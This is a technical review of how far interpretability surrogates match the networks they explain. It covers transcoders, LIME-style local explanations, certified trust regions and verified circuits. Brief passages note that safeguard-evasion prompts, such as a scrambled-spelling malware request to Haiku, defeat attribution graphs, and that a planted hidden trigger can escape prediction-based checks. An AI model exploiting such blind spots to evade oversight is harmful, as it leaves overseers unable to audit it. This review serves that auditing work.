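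These tests are fairly lenient. The experimenters usually changed several features at once, kept attention frozen, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. In a broader check, they made the same change in the local model and the real network and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, most of all in the sizes of the effects.

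The method explains some prompts only partly. When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks the option with 1945. The graph shows that the answer "B" came from a feature active on the correct option, but not how the network knew which option was correct, because that happens in the attention patterns that the method freezes. In another case, Haiku refuses a request for malware that is written in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words consists of error terms, so nobody can trace the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being unlike typical text. Attempts to evade a model's safeguards are often unlike typical text too, so the method may be least informative about the prompts that safety engineers most need to understand.

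The local model therefore lets its makers say which features account for the output on one prompt and how much remains unexplained. For a second prompt they need a second graph. Addition is a partial exception, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record exactly when each feature was active. This also showed that feature labels have a domain, because some that they had assigned from samples of text alone turned out to be wrong. For example, they had labelled a feature for "6 + 9 in the last place" as "a sum ending in 5".

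### From the same mechanism to new inputs

Researchers hope for explanations that apply to more than one prompt. The best argument for extending claims beyond a tested domain starts from mechanistic faithfulness. If each step of the surrogate computes the same function as the matching step of the network, the two must agree on every input, including untested ones.

Transcoders seem well suited to this argument because they have to match the network layer by layer. In an 18-layer network, a 100-token prompt provides 100 next-token predictions to compare, but about 1,800 internal vectors. Olah (2025) illustrates the point with sorting algorithms in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope that matching every layer's activity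 on a broad range of text will keep the transcoder's mechanism close to the network's.

The premise is not established, because two steps are the same function only if they agree on all inputs to that step, and researchers have compared them only on a sample. Matching each layer is stronger evidence than matching only the output, but a claim about a layer still needs a stated input domain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with zero error on its training data could still compute a different function and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

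### A feature that the layer lacks

Olah built a small example of this in an informal note and asks readers to treat all of the note's claims with low confidence.

The network is one layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovers the original layer's units almost exactly.

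Olah then repeated one data point p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training examples in the main demonstration. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on p and outputs p. The original layer has no such unit and treats p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers no longer responded to p.

The penalty on active features causes this. The correct method needs three active features for p, one for each 1, whereas the memorised method needs only one. Olah found that such features form when the data point recurs often enough and the penalty is strong enough, and that the product of recurrence and penalty strength determines how much memorisation occurs.

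A version with three numbers, simple enough to check by hand, shows why the training error cannot reveal this. Suppose that every training input either has one number between 0 and 1 and two zeros, or is p = (1, 1, 1). The layer should return each of these unchanged. Consider a transcoder with four features:

- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which writes to the first output, and two similar features for the second and third;
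- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes to all three outputs.

On (0.7, 0, 0), only the first feature is active, and on p, only the last is active, with value 1. The output is correct in both cases. The transcoder has zero error on all the training data and never uses more than one feature at a time, so it scores better than the correct solution on the training objective. But on (1, 1, 0), all four features are zero, and the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0) while the real layer returns (1, 1, 0).

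The difference can be detected from derivatives at p, without any new inputs. If the first number of p drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer returns (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A layer's Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each output is to each input. At p, the real layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input, while the transcoder's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

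Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates the difference from its effect on random directions. In the toy model, the added term removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly distorted.

Matching derivatives as well as outputs supports a modest extension of the domain. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear, so two such layers with the same output and the same Jacobian at a point agree throughout the surrounding region where both stay linear, but they may differ outside it.

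Olah also notes that a transcoder could satisfy the new term with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would contribute to the derivatives while adding little to the activity penalty. He adds that matching the Jacobian perfectly may be the wrong target in a real network. Researchers believe that real networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several shared neurons. Part of the Jacobian would then be a by-product of this sharing, and a good explanation should leave that part out.

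### Skipped steps

In Olah's toy example, the wrong mechanism eventually produces a wrong output, but a wrong mechanism can also give the right output on every input. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and the two will agree on every pair of numbers. Georg Lange, who works on cross-layer transcoders, uses multiplication to argue that mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger claim than agreement on unfamiliar data. Testing a surrogate on new inputs can therefore reveal a wrong mechanism but cannot confirm that the mechanism is right.

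A safety argument about a network's outputs needs an account of the mechanism that produces them only when some inputs remain untested or when engineers want to predict the effects of altering the network. In those cases, evidence for the mechanism has to come from inside the network, through interventions or derivatives.

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the standard training objective favours the wrong mechanism. They tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid how the model had produced them.

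Suppose a network's first layer checks whether A and B are both true, and its second layer checks whether that result and C are both true. A faithful transcoder has a feature for each check, so two features are active when A, B and C are all true. A cross-layer transcoder can instead have one first-layer feature for "A, B and C", which writes the outputs of both layers, and another for "A and B but not C", which writes only the first layer's output. At most one of these features is active at a time. If every write has length 1, the cross-layer transcoder's penalty when all three are true is tanh(√2 · c), which is always lower than the faithful transcoder's 2 tanh(c).

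This transcoder is exact on all eight combinations of A, B and C, but it omits the network's real second step. As a result, if an experimenter forces the result of the first check to "false" while A, B and C are all true, the network's final answer changes but the transcoder's doesn't.

The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary. Lange and colleagues found that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case in a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph leaves this out. They note that if the network works this way, the cross-layer version is unfaithful. They use it anyway because its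 graphs are much easier to read, with average paths of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 in one example.

This weakens the argument based on sorting algorithms, because a cross-layer transcoder can compute later contents of memory in advance, whereas an ordinary transcoder has to compute each layer's output from that layer's input. The cross-layer transcoder still has to produce the right contents of memory at every step.

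### Replacing layers in a vision model

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement changes as a transcoder replaces more of a network. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its vision part is a 12-layer transformer that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the model classifies the image from this token's final state.

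For the smaller of the two CLIP models they tested and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, they counted how often the replacement changed the predicted category:

| MLPs replaced | Tokens affected | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10–11 | Patches | −0.13 | 2.5% |
| Layers 7–11 | Patches | +0.05 | 15.0% |
| Layers 0–11 | Patches | −11.1 | 35.2% |
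| Layers 0–11 | CLS only | +0.07 | 10.4% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity here. When the transcoder replaced the patch computations in layers 7 to 11, accuracy stayed the same although 15% of the predictions changed, because corrections to the network's mistakes offset new ones. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the CLS replacement as reliable. That is fair if the goal is a classifier of equal quality, but one in ten of its predictions differs from the original network's.

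The 2.5% is also a less demanding result than it seems, because it reflects the replacement of only one layer, layer 10. The last layer's MLP changes the patches only after attention has finished moving information between tokens, so its patch outputs can never reach the CLS token. Replacing them alone did not change accuracy at all in any version tested.

Reconstruction was good on average for this model and dataset, with an R² of about 0.9 across layers. As in the language model, single layers scored well, but the replacement disagreed substantially with the original when all the layers ran together. A claim about a replacement model therefore has to name the replaced parts as well as the inputs. On CIFAR-100, replacing everything for all tokens reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 51.1% with cross-layer transcoders and to 53.9% with ordinary ones. Writing across layers did not improve the match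 to the original model in this setting.

### Refitting after a distribution shift

These tests used inputs similar to the training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied what happens when the inputs differ from that data, and proposed a repair. In their explanation, a layer's activity vectors lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and a transcoder learns to write along those directions. New inputs make the network use partly different directions.

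To measure the mismatch, they take the r main directions of the layer's activity on the new inputs and the r main directions in which the transcoder writes. The distance Δ between the two sets is what they call the faithfulness gap. They prove that

(γ/2) · Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) · Δ².

The excess loss is the average squared size of the activity that the transcoder's directions miss, minus the same quantity for the best possible set of r directions. The constants describe how concentrated the new activity is. λ₁ and λ_d are its strengths along the strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in strength from the r-th direction to the next.

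The repair first rotates the transcoder's writing directions onto those that the network uses on the new inputs. It then refits the writing weights to reduce reconstruction error while keeping them close to the rotated version. The reading weights stay fixed, so the repair doesn't change which features are active. The procedure needs about 2,000 activity vectors from the new inputs and takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small.

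Lim and colleagues tested the repair on web text from after the models' training, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to induce false statements. Among other things, they measured how much the network's average prediction loss changes when the transcoder's output replaces the real one. For GPT-2 small, the repair reduced this change from 0.028 to 0.017 on the newer web text, from 0.020 to 0.001 on the filings, and from 0.047 to 0.001 on HaluEval. It did better than full retraining on the new data in all three cases. The improvement was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a related tool that reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity. The change in loss on HaluEval fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

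A second measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's output score falls when experimenters remove the 32 most important features. A larger fall indicates that the explanation has picked out features that matter. When Lim and colleagues applied the steps separately to the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, the two quantities came apart:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
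| Original transcoder | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation worse on this measure. The theorem is correct about the activity that the transcoder's directions fail to capture, but capturing that activity is only one requirement for a good explanation. Rotation aligned the transcoder with the right set of directions but left individual features badly matched to their new outputs. The name "faithfulness gap" therefore overstates what the gap measures.

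In terms of declared domains, the repair quickly produces a new surrogate for a new domain. It requires a sample of the new inputs, so somebody has to notice the shift first, and inputs that arrive before then are not covered. The old feature labels may also stop being valid. In one example, the transcoder explained GPT-2's prediction of "American" with the same three features, at the same strengths, before and after the repair. Together, these features lowered the scores of nationality words relative to other words before the repair (−0.55) and raised them afterwards (+1.39). Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a feature's activity does not preserve its meaning. Their main tests also adapted the explainer for one layer, so they do not show whether errors would still compound across a full replacement model.

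### Transcoders compared with the network's own neurons

A transcoder that has found the mechanism of an MLP should predict the MLP's effect on the output better than a crude selection of the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether transcoders do in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons, typically around 50, and set the others to zero. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate features.

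Without further adjustment, this method reconstructed the MLP's output in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, less accurately than a constant guess would have. Training a single linear map to correct the selected neurons' output brought the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original network's below that of transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still considerably higher. Other models showed the same pattern.

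Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the network's behaviour. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the neurons, because the linear map's training objective included KL divergence itself, whereas the usual transcoder objective includes only reconstruction error and sparsity. But it still shows that surrogates can rank differently by reconstruction error than by agreement with the network's predictions, so researchers who claim fidelity need to state which of the two they mean.

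They also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with reading and writing directions that both match the same neuron closely. These "neuron features" accounted for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of most of the 13 public transcoders they examined. Three results suggest that the other features have a weaker connection to the network's mechanism:

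- The overall similarity between the Jacobians of transcoder and MLP was only about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same value, and the others alone reached about 0.05.
- Two transcoders trained from different random starting points shared few features. With a million features each, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features.
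- In one of the two training methods, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting values.

The second result counts against the argument from mechanism. If two training runs reconstruct the same layer about equally well with mostly different features, good reconstruction is not enough evidence that either run's features are the network's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not conclude that the remaining features are useless. When they looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature for 76% of the phrases and a neuron for almost none. Such a feature can help a reader see what information the layer contains, even if the layer does not use that feature in its computation.

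A similarity of 0.3 is also hard to interpret, because Olah's point about shared neurons implies that a good explanation would score below 1, and nobody has established how far below. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared derivatives and did not test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond alike to larger interventions. They studied base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and used mostly English text.

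They looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders, using two public ones. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. This is consistent with Lange and colleagues' argument that such features skip steps the network performs, but it does not prove it, because a feature could differ from every single neuron and still represent a real combination of several. In one case the pair studied, the model activated three neurons with mixed meanings when it translated the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded only to red.

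## Regions in which a local explanation can be trusted

The local replacement model built by Ameisen and colleagues matches a network on one prompt, which is no evidence that it would match on another. Local surrogates, an older and more common kind of explanation, also start from a single input, but people expect them to hold for similar inputs, and their developers seldom state how similar those inputs must be.

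### A simple model around one input

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Suppose a bank's network gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of repaying. LIME generates many variations on the application, runs the network on each, weights the results by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear formula with a few features. In the notation of *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), it minimises the usual sum of departure from the network and complexity,

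L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here πₓ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from the input x. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations, as the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out.

LIME's weights fade gradually with distance from the explained input, so its formula has no boundary. A loan officer who applies the formula to the next applicant has to guess whether it still holds. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations of positive credit decisions to predict the decisions on other applicants. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on three datasets.

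Changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues took a small network with two input features and fitted linear surrogates to samples from circles of different sizes around the same point. The first feature counted in favour of the predicted class in the largest circle but against it in the smaller ones. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. They argue that a region small enough for any simple model to fit is probably of little use, so simplicity and fidelity have to be weighed against coverage. Between two equally simple and faithful surrogates, they prefer the one that covers more.

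### Growing and shrinking a box

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents Ecertify, a method for finding the missing boundary of an existing explanation. Ecertify searches for the largest box around x in which the surrogate and the network agree. The box contains every input whose features all lie within the same half-width w of those of x. The method needs only the network's outputs, and it works with any explanation that can be applied to inputs other than x.

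Fidelity at a point is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, and the main experiments require at least 0.75, so the two outputs can differ by up to 0.25. This is a generous tolerance when the output is a probability. If the network gives 0.6 and the surrogate gives 0.4, they count as agreeing, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept the applicant on one figure and reject them on the other.

The search runs as follows:

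1. Pick a trial half-width and sample points inside that box, skipping any smaller box that has already passed.
2. If all the samples agree, mark the box as certified and try a larger one. Double the half-width, or go halfway to the upper limit if an earlier failure has set one.
3. If a sample is a disagreement input, find the feature in which it lies closest to x, ignoring distances within the certified half-width. Make that distance the new upper limit, and next try the midpoint between the certified half-width and the limit.
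4. After a fixed number of rounds (ten in the experiments), return the largest certified box.

For example, let x be the origin of a space with two features, and suppose the first search finds a disagreement at (0.9, 0.6). The limit becomes 0.6 and the next trial 0.3. If that box passes, the next trial is 0.45. A half-width of 0.8 would exclude the disagreement, so the rule shrinks the box more than necessary.

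Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways of using the query budget in step 1. Uniform sampling draws points at random from the whole box. Uniform incremental sampling picks random centres, samples a cloud of points around each, and doubles the number of centres each round. Adaptive incremental sampling also starts from random centres, but it repeatedly discards the half whose clouds showed better agreement and concentrates its queries on the rest.

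### What a failed search proves

Suppose a surrogate and its network disagree on 0.001% of a box's volume. A search that draws 10,000 uniform samples from the box will miss every disagreement with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90.5%. Finding no disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the two agree everywhere in the box. As in the earlier worked example, it shows only, with 95% confidence, that they disagree on no more than about 0.03% of the volume.

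The paper's synthetic test shows how small the dangerous share can be. Near the origin, the network's output is the sum of its d inputs, x₁ + … + x_d. The surrogate has a slope of 0.75 in each direction instead of 1, so the two differ by

0.25 · |x₁ + … + x_d|.

In a box of half-width w, the error is largest at the two corners where all d inputs equal w or all equal −w. It is 0.25 · d · w there, so it stays within the tolerance of 0.25 only if w ≤ 1/d. The largest allowed half-width is 1 with one input and 0.0001 with 10,000 inputs. The slope error in each direction is the same in both cases, but small errors in many inputs can add up.

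At a random point, the contributions of the individual coordinates mostly cancel. If the box is twice as wide as it should be, with w = 2/d, the surrogate and the network disagree on at most a fraction 2e^(−d/8) of the inputs in it. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. The fraction is below 0.001% for d = 100 and less than one part in 10^500 for d = 10,000, where no feasible number of uniform samples would reveal that the box is too wide.

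Yet with 10,000 queries, all three strategies returned half-widths between 0.000089 and 0.000094 at d = 10,000, very close to the right answer. The shrinking rule is probably the main reason. Nearly every random point in a box of half-width 1 is a disagreement input at that dimension, and the smallest of 10,000 random coordinates between 0 and 1 averages about 0.0001. If the search starts from a half-width of 1, its first failure sets a limit near the correct value by coincidence, and every narrower box then passes. Consistent with this explanation, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions when they set the limit at the mean or largest coordinate of the disagreement input instead of the smallest.

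The paper also gives a formula for the reliability of the search. For Q uniform samples, the probability that the worst fidelity found is within ε of the true worst is at least

1 − exp(−Q · F),

where F is the chance that a single sample comes that close to the worst case. Nobody knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, which cannot contain much information about a corner that no sample has reached. For 10,000 uniform samples at d = 10,000, this estimate makes the bound 1.000. An alternative based on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, gives 0.07 for the same case. The second figure is the more believable, because the true F in this example is practically zero.

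Only a proof can rule out disagreement between a surrogate and the network throughout a box. A verifier can sometimes provide one, as can a known limit on how fast the network's output changes. If the output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and a linear surrogate with weights α matches the network exactly at x, then at distance r they differ by at most (l + ‖α‖) · r. This guarantees, without running the network, that they agree to within δ wherever r ≤ δ/(l + ‖α‖). Ecertify can start from this region and search outwards.

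### Results on images and credit applications

The tests on real data covered two image networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, and tree-based models for two tabular datasets, including HELOC, which contains home-equity credit applications with 23 features. On five representative inputs from each dataset, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their strategies with a general-purpose optimiser that also needs only the model's outputs. Most of the half-widths were similar, and the new strategies were much faster. Uniform sampling did best on HELOC, the uniform incremental version on CIFAR-10 and the adaptive one on ImageNet. The similarity in half-widths is weaker support than it appears, because the optimiser ran inside the same loop and so used the same shrinking rule.

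LIME's boxes were typically much wider than those of SHAP, which divides a prediction into one contribution per feature. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at x but loses accuracy quickly away from it, while LIME may be slightly wrong at x but stays within the tolerance over a greater distance. For one credit applicant, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 at x and a wide box. It highlighted the average age of the accounts and the number in good standing, while SHAP highlighted an external risk score. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at x, so it had no box, while SHAP had one. A stricter tolerance would produce more cases like the second, so the comparison of widths holds only for the tolerance used. The ImageNet comparison also used a weak form of LIME, fitted to only ten variations of each image to save time.

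Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that one certified explanation could serve many applicants. On HELOC, they needed explanations for only about a tenth of the applicants to cover the rest, which saved 80% of the queries, and average fidelity on the covered applicants stayed above 0.75. But they counted an applicant as covered when the 60% of features that LIME ranked most important fell inside the box. When they raised the share to 80%, the boxes covered almost nobody else. The certificate applies only when all of the features fall inside the box, so it covers little more than the applicant it was made for. The case for reuse depends instead on the separate check of average fidelity, which left out applicants whose own explanation failed the threshold.

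### Boxes that people can read

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) gives each feature its own interval. A loan officer could read the resulting region as a rule, such as "age 30 to 45, income $40,000 to $70,000". Separate intervals also let the region be narrow for a feature the model is sensitive to and stay wide for the others.

Their guarantee is weaker than Ecertify's goal but better supported. They require 99% purity, meaning that the surrogate and model agree on at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. A single test uses 459 fresh random points, because 0.99^459 is just under 1%, and one disagreement rejects the box. The algorithm then adds that point to its list of places to avoid, proposes a new box and tests again. Repeated attempts make it more likely that an insufficiently pure box will pass by chance, so each test is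 stricter than the last, by enough to keep the total chance of error within 1%. The boxes that passed had a measured purity of about 99.99%.

Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of model evaluations grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is about 155 million for 30 features. Their approximate method finds an interval for each feature alone and gradually merges them. It used about 245,000 evaluations for a linear surrogate on a medical dataset with 30 features, and it is far from practical for images.

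One experiment used linear surrogates that gave a chosen feature no weight, and compared the boxes built for two versions of a model, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the box was much narrower along that feature when the model used it. A region's width can therefore reveal a misleading explanation, although the experiment used inputs selected because the surrogate clearly failed along that feature.

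On artificial data with known clusters, the boxes for linear surrogates contained on average 82% of the surrounding cluster in two dimensions and 53% in ten. Spherical regions that passed the same statistical test contained 8% and 0.5%.

Purity is a share of volume, but the second term of the risk bound depends on a share of the inputs met in use, and the two can differ greatly. If real inputs are concentrated in the impure 1% of a box, most of them could be disagreement inputs even though the certificate is correct.

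### Newer guarantees

Several papers since 2025 have tightened the claims that can be made about a local surrogate, but average agreement on generated neighbours is still a common measure, as in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026).

A linear surrogate fitted to the neighbourhood of an input x need not match the network's output at x itself. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically does not match it, so the applicant receives an explanation of a score that the network did not give. Their own surrogates avoid this by matching the network at x by construction. They use at most k features, which are yes-or-no statements such as "income above $65,000". The domain is a distribution over neighbours of x in which each feature flips with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). The user sets σ in advance, and at σ = 3 about 5% of the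 features flip.

Their guarantee limits how far, on average, the network's scores differ from the applicant's among neighbours to whom the surrogate gives the applicant's score. The average squared difference in this group is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the surrogate's average squared error over the whole neighbourhood. All neighbours that share the applicant's k relevant features belong to the group, and the factor is one divided by their probability. With five features it is about 1.3 at σ = 3, but 32 at σ = 0, where every input is equally likely. The bound is therefore close to useless for a wide domain. It is informative for a narrow one, though individual scores can still differ by more than the average.

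*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lets users set the confidence level at which an explanation must reproduce the classifier's prediction. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim that is easier to check. Their rule-based surrogate must match the network on every observation so far, but they guarantee nothing about other inputs. When a new observation contradicts the rules, an algorithm revises them and the maintainers document the change.

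Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, show that agreement on sampled data can mislead. They construct two models that are identical except that one gives weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. No statistic computed from the models' predictions on those data can distinguish them, but their outputs differ when the feature is nonzero in use. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker would behave the same way. They conclude that detecting such a difference requires access to the model's internals.

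That conclusion holds for anyone who can only observe predictions on sampled data, but an engineer who can choose the queries can set the feature to 1 and check the prediction. Ecertify does something similar if the box is wide enough to reach the active value, because it varies even features that are constant in the data. But if the trigger is a particular combination of many features, random points will almost never hit it, just as they miss the corners in the synthetic example.

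### Domains fitted to the surrogate

Ecertify and the method of Havasi and colleagues both build a domain from places where the surrogate has done well. A critic can object, largely correctly, that this makes the surrogate look better than it is. If a continuous surrogate matches a continuous network at x, some box around x always passes, however bad the surrogate is. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their method also applies to a constant function. Its box is the region where the network's output hardly changes, so the constant receives a certificate even though it explains nothing. The mere existence of a certified region is therefore not evidence for an explanation.

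Shrinking D to exclude an input on which the models disagree does not lower the risk bound. It moves that input's probability from the second term, disagreement inside D, to the first, inputs outside D. The sum stays the same, or rises if the smaller domain also excludes inputs on which the models agreed. Fitting the domain this way makes the surrogate look more faithful only when someone reports fidelity without coverage.

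Searching for a domain can also overfit the samples used in the search. Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidate domains on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps one in which it saw no disagreement. The 95% bound on the disagreement rate must then rise from 0.03% to 0.1% to hold for all the candidates at once. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses this principle to derive sample sizes for trees that imitate language models, and the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate trees. It is simpler to fix the domain and then draw 10,000 new inputs from inside it. If the surrogate and the network agree on all of them, the bound returns to 0.03%. These inputs should be of the kind the network receives in use, since uniform samples measure only the share of the domain's volume in which the two disagree.

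Neither remedy ensures that the domain matters to anyone. To ensure that, someone has to choose the domain before testing, on grounds unrelated to the surrogate. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* allows for this by defining a global explanation relative to a region, such as the inputs on which the network is intended for use, and a local one relative to a ball of stated radius. Engineers can also derive the region from operating data, as some have done for aircraft landing systems. A surrogate can fail on a domain chosen this way, so passing is evidence that it is faithful there.

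The searched boxes then measure how much of the intended domain the surrogates cover. On HELOC, strict membership would require almost one box per applicant. A bank that assembled them would have thousands of formulas, which together would be no easier to understand than the model they explain.

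## Circuits proven to match a network over a set of inputs

A verifier is software that proves or refutes that a network has a given property for every input in a region, so it can rule out disagreements that a search such as Ecertify might miss. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used a verifier to find circuits in small image networks and prove that each circuit agrees with its network throughout a declared region.

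### An input-robust circuit

The region consists of small balls around a few chosen images x₁, …, x_k. The ball B(x, r) contains every image that can be made from x by changing each pixel by at most r. A circuit is input-robust if it stays within the tolerance of the network on every input in every ball:

|g(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in B(x₁, r) ∪ … ∪ B(x_k, r).

This is the scoped claim with the union of balls as the declared domain and g as the circuit with all other components held at fixed values. Pixel values can vary continuously, so each ball contains infinitely many inputs and testing cannot cover them all.

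A verifier normally checks one network, using a region of inputs and a forbidden output condition that the user supplies. It proves that no input in the region produces the forbidden output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. To compare two models, Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one network that gives both the same input and outputs both sets of scores. The forbidden condition is that the two sets of scores differ by more than δ.

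A verifier can prove a tighter bound on the difference between a network and its circuit if it accounts for both receiving the same input. Suppose the network is f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1 · ReLU(x − 1), the circuit g(x) = ReLU(x) keeps only the first term, and x lies between 0 and 2. Then f ranges from 0 to 2.1 and g from 0 to 2. Using only these ranges, the verifier can prove only that f and g differ by at most 2.1. If it uses the same x in both, the common term cancels, and it can prove that they differ by at most 0.1.

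### Finding the circuit

Hadad and colleagues start from the whole network and set its components to zero one at a time, from the last layers to the first. They leave a component out if the remaining circuit still passes a test. The sampling version tests whether the circuit and the network agree on three images from the same class. In the proven version, the verifier must prove that they agree throughout the balls around those images.

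They applied both versions to four networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small photographs in ten categories, and GTSRB German traffic signs. TaxiNet contains synthetic runway images, from which a network predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, for the others. Each row below averages about 100 circuits:

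| Network | Components | Radius r | Tolerance δ | Size, sampling | Held across region, sampling | Size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

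Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The proven circuits were all guaranteed to hold across the region, because the procedure removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the rest still agrees with the network. Most circuits found by sampling failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them, and preventing this required only one to three extra components on average.

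A failure here means that at least one input in the region is a disagreement input, even if most are not. The figures exclude circuits whose check timed out, which were 5% of the total on TaxiNet and less than 2% elsewhere.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because the sampling version tested each candidate only on the three original images. A baseline that sampled or searched for disagreements inside the balls around those images would probably have done better. The search also keeps removing components as long as the difference stays within δ, so the final circuit may be close to that limit even on the original images. Hadad and colleagues write that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits, but their results are milder, with 73.7% of those circuits holding on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.007.

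### What counts as agreement

For the three classification networks, the proof concerns only the logit of the correct class. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, raising one by 2 multiplies the odds of its class by about 7. Raising it by 5, the tolerance on GTSRB, multiplies those odds by about 148.

A circuit can also pass when its top-scoring class differs from the network's. Suppose the network scores "cat" at 7 and "dog" at 6, while the circuit scores them at 5.5 and 6. The "cat" scores differ by 1.5, which is within the tolerance of 2, but the top-scoring class is "cat" for the network and "dog" for the circuit. A safety argument about the top-scoring class therefore needs a different measure.

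Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria for agreement on MNIST. The first required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Circuits found by sampling averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them met this criterion over the whole input set, while the proven circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. The second required every score to stay within 4 of the network's. Only 6% of the sampled circuits met it, and the proven circuits averaged 28.1 of the network's 34 neurons. The choice of which outputs have to agree therefore strongly affects both how well sampling works and how simple a proven circuit can be.

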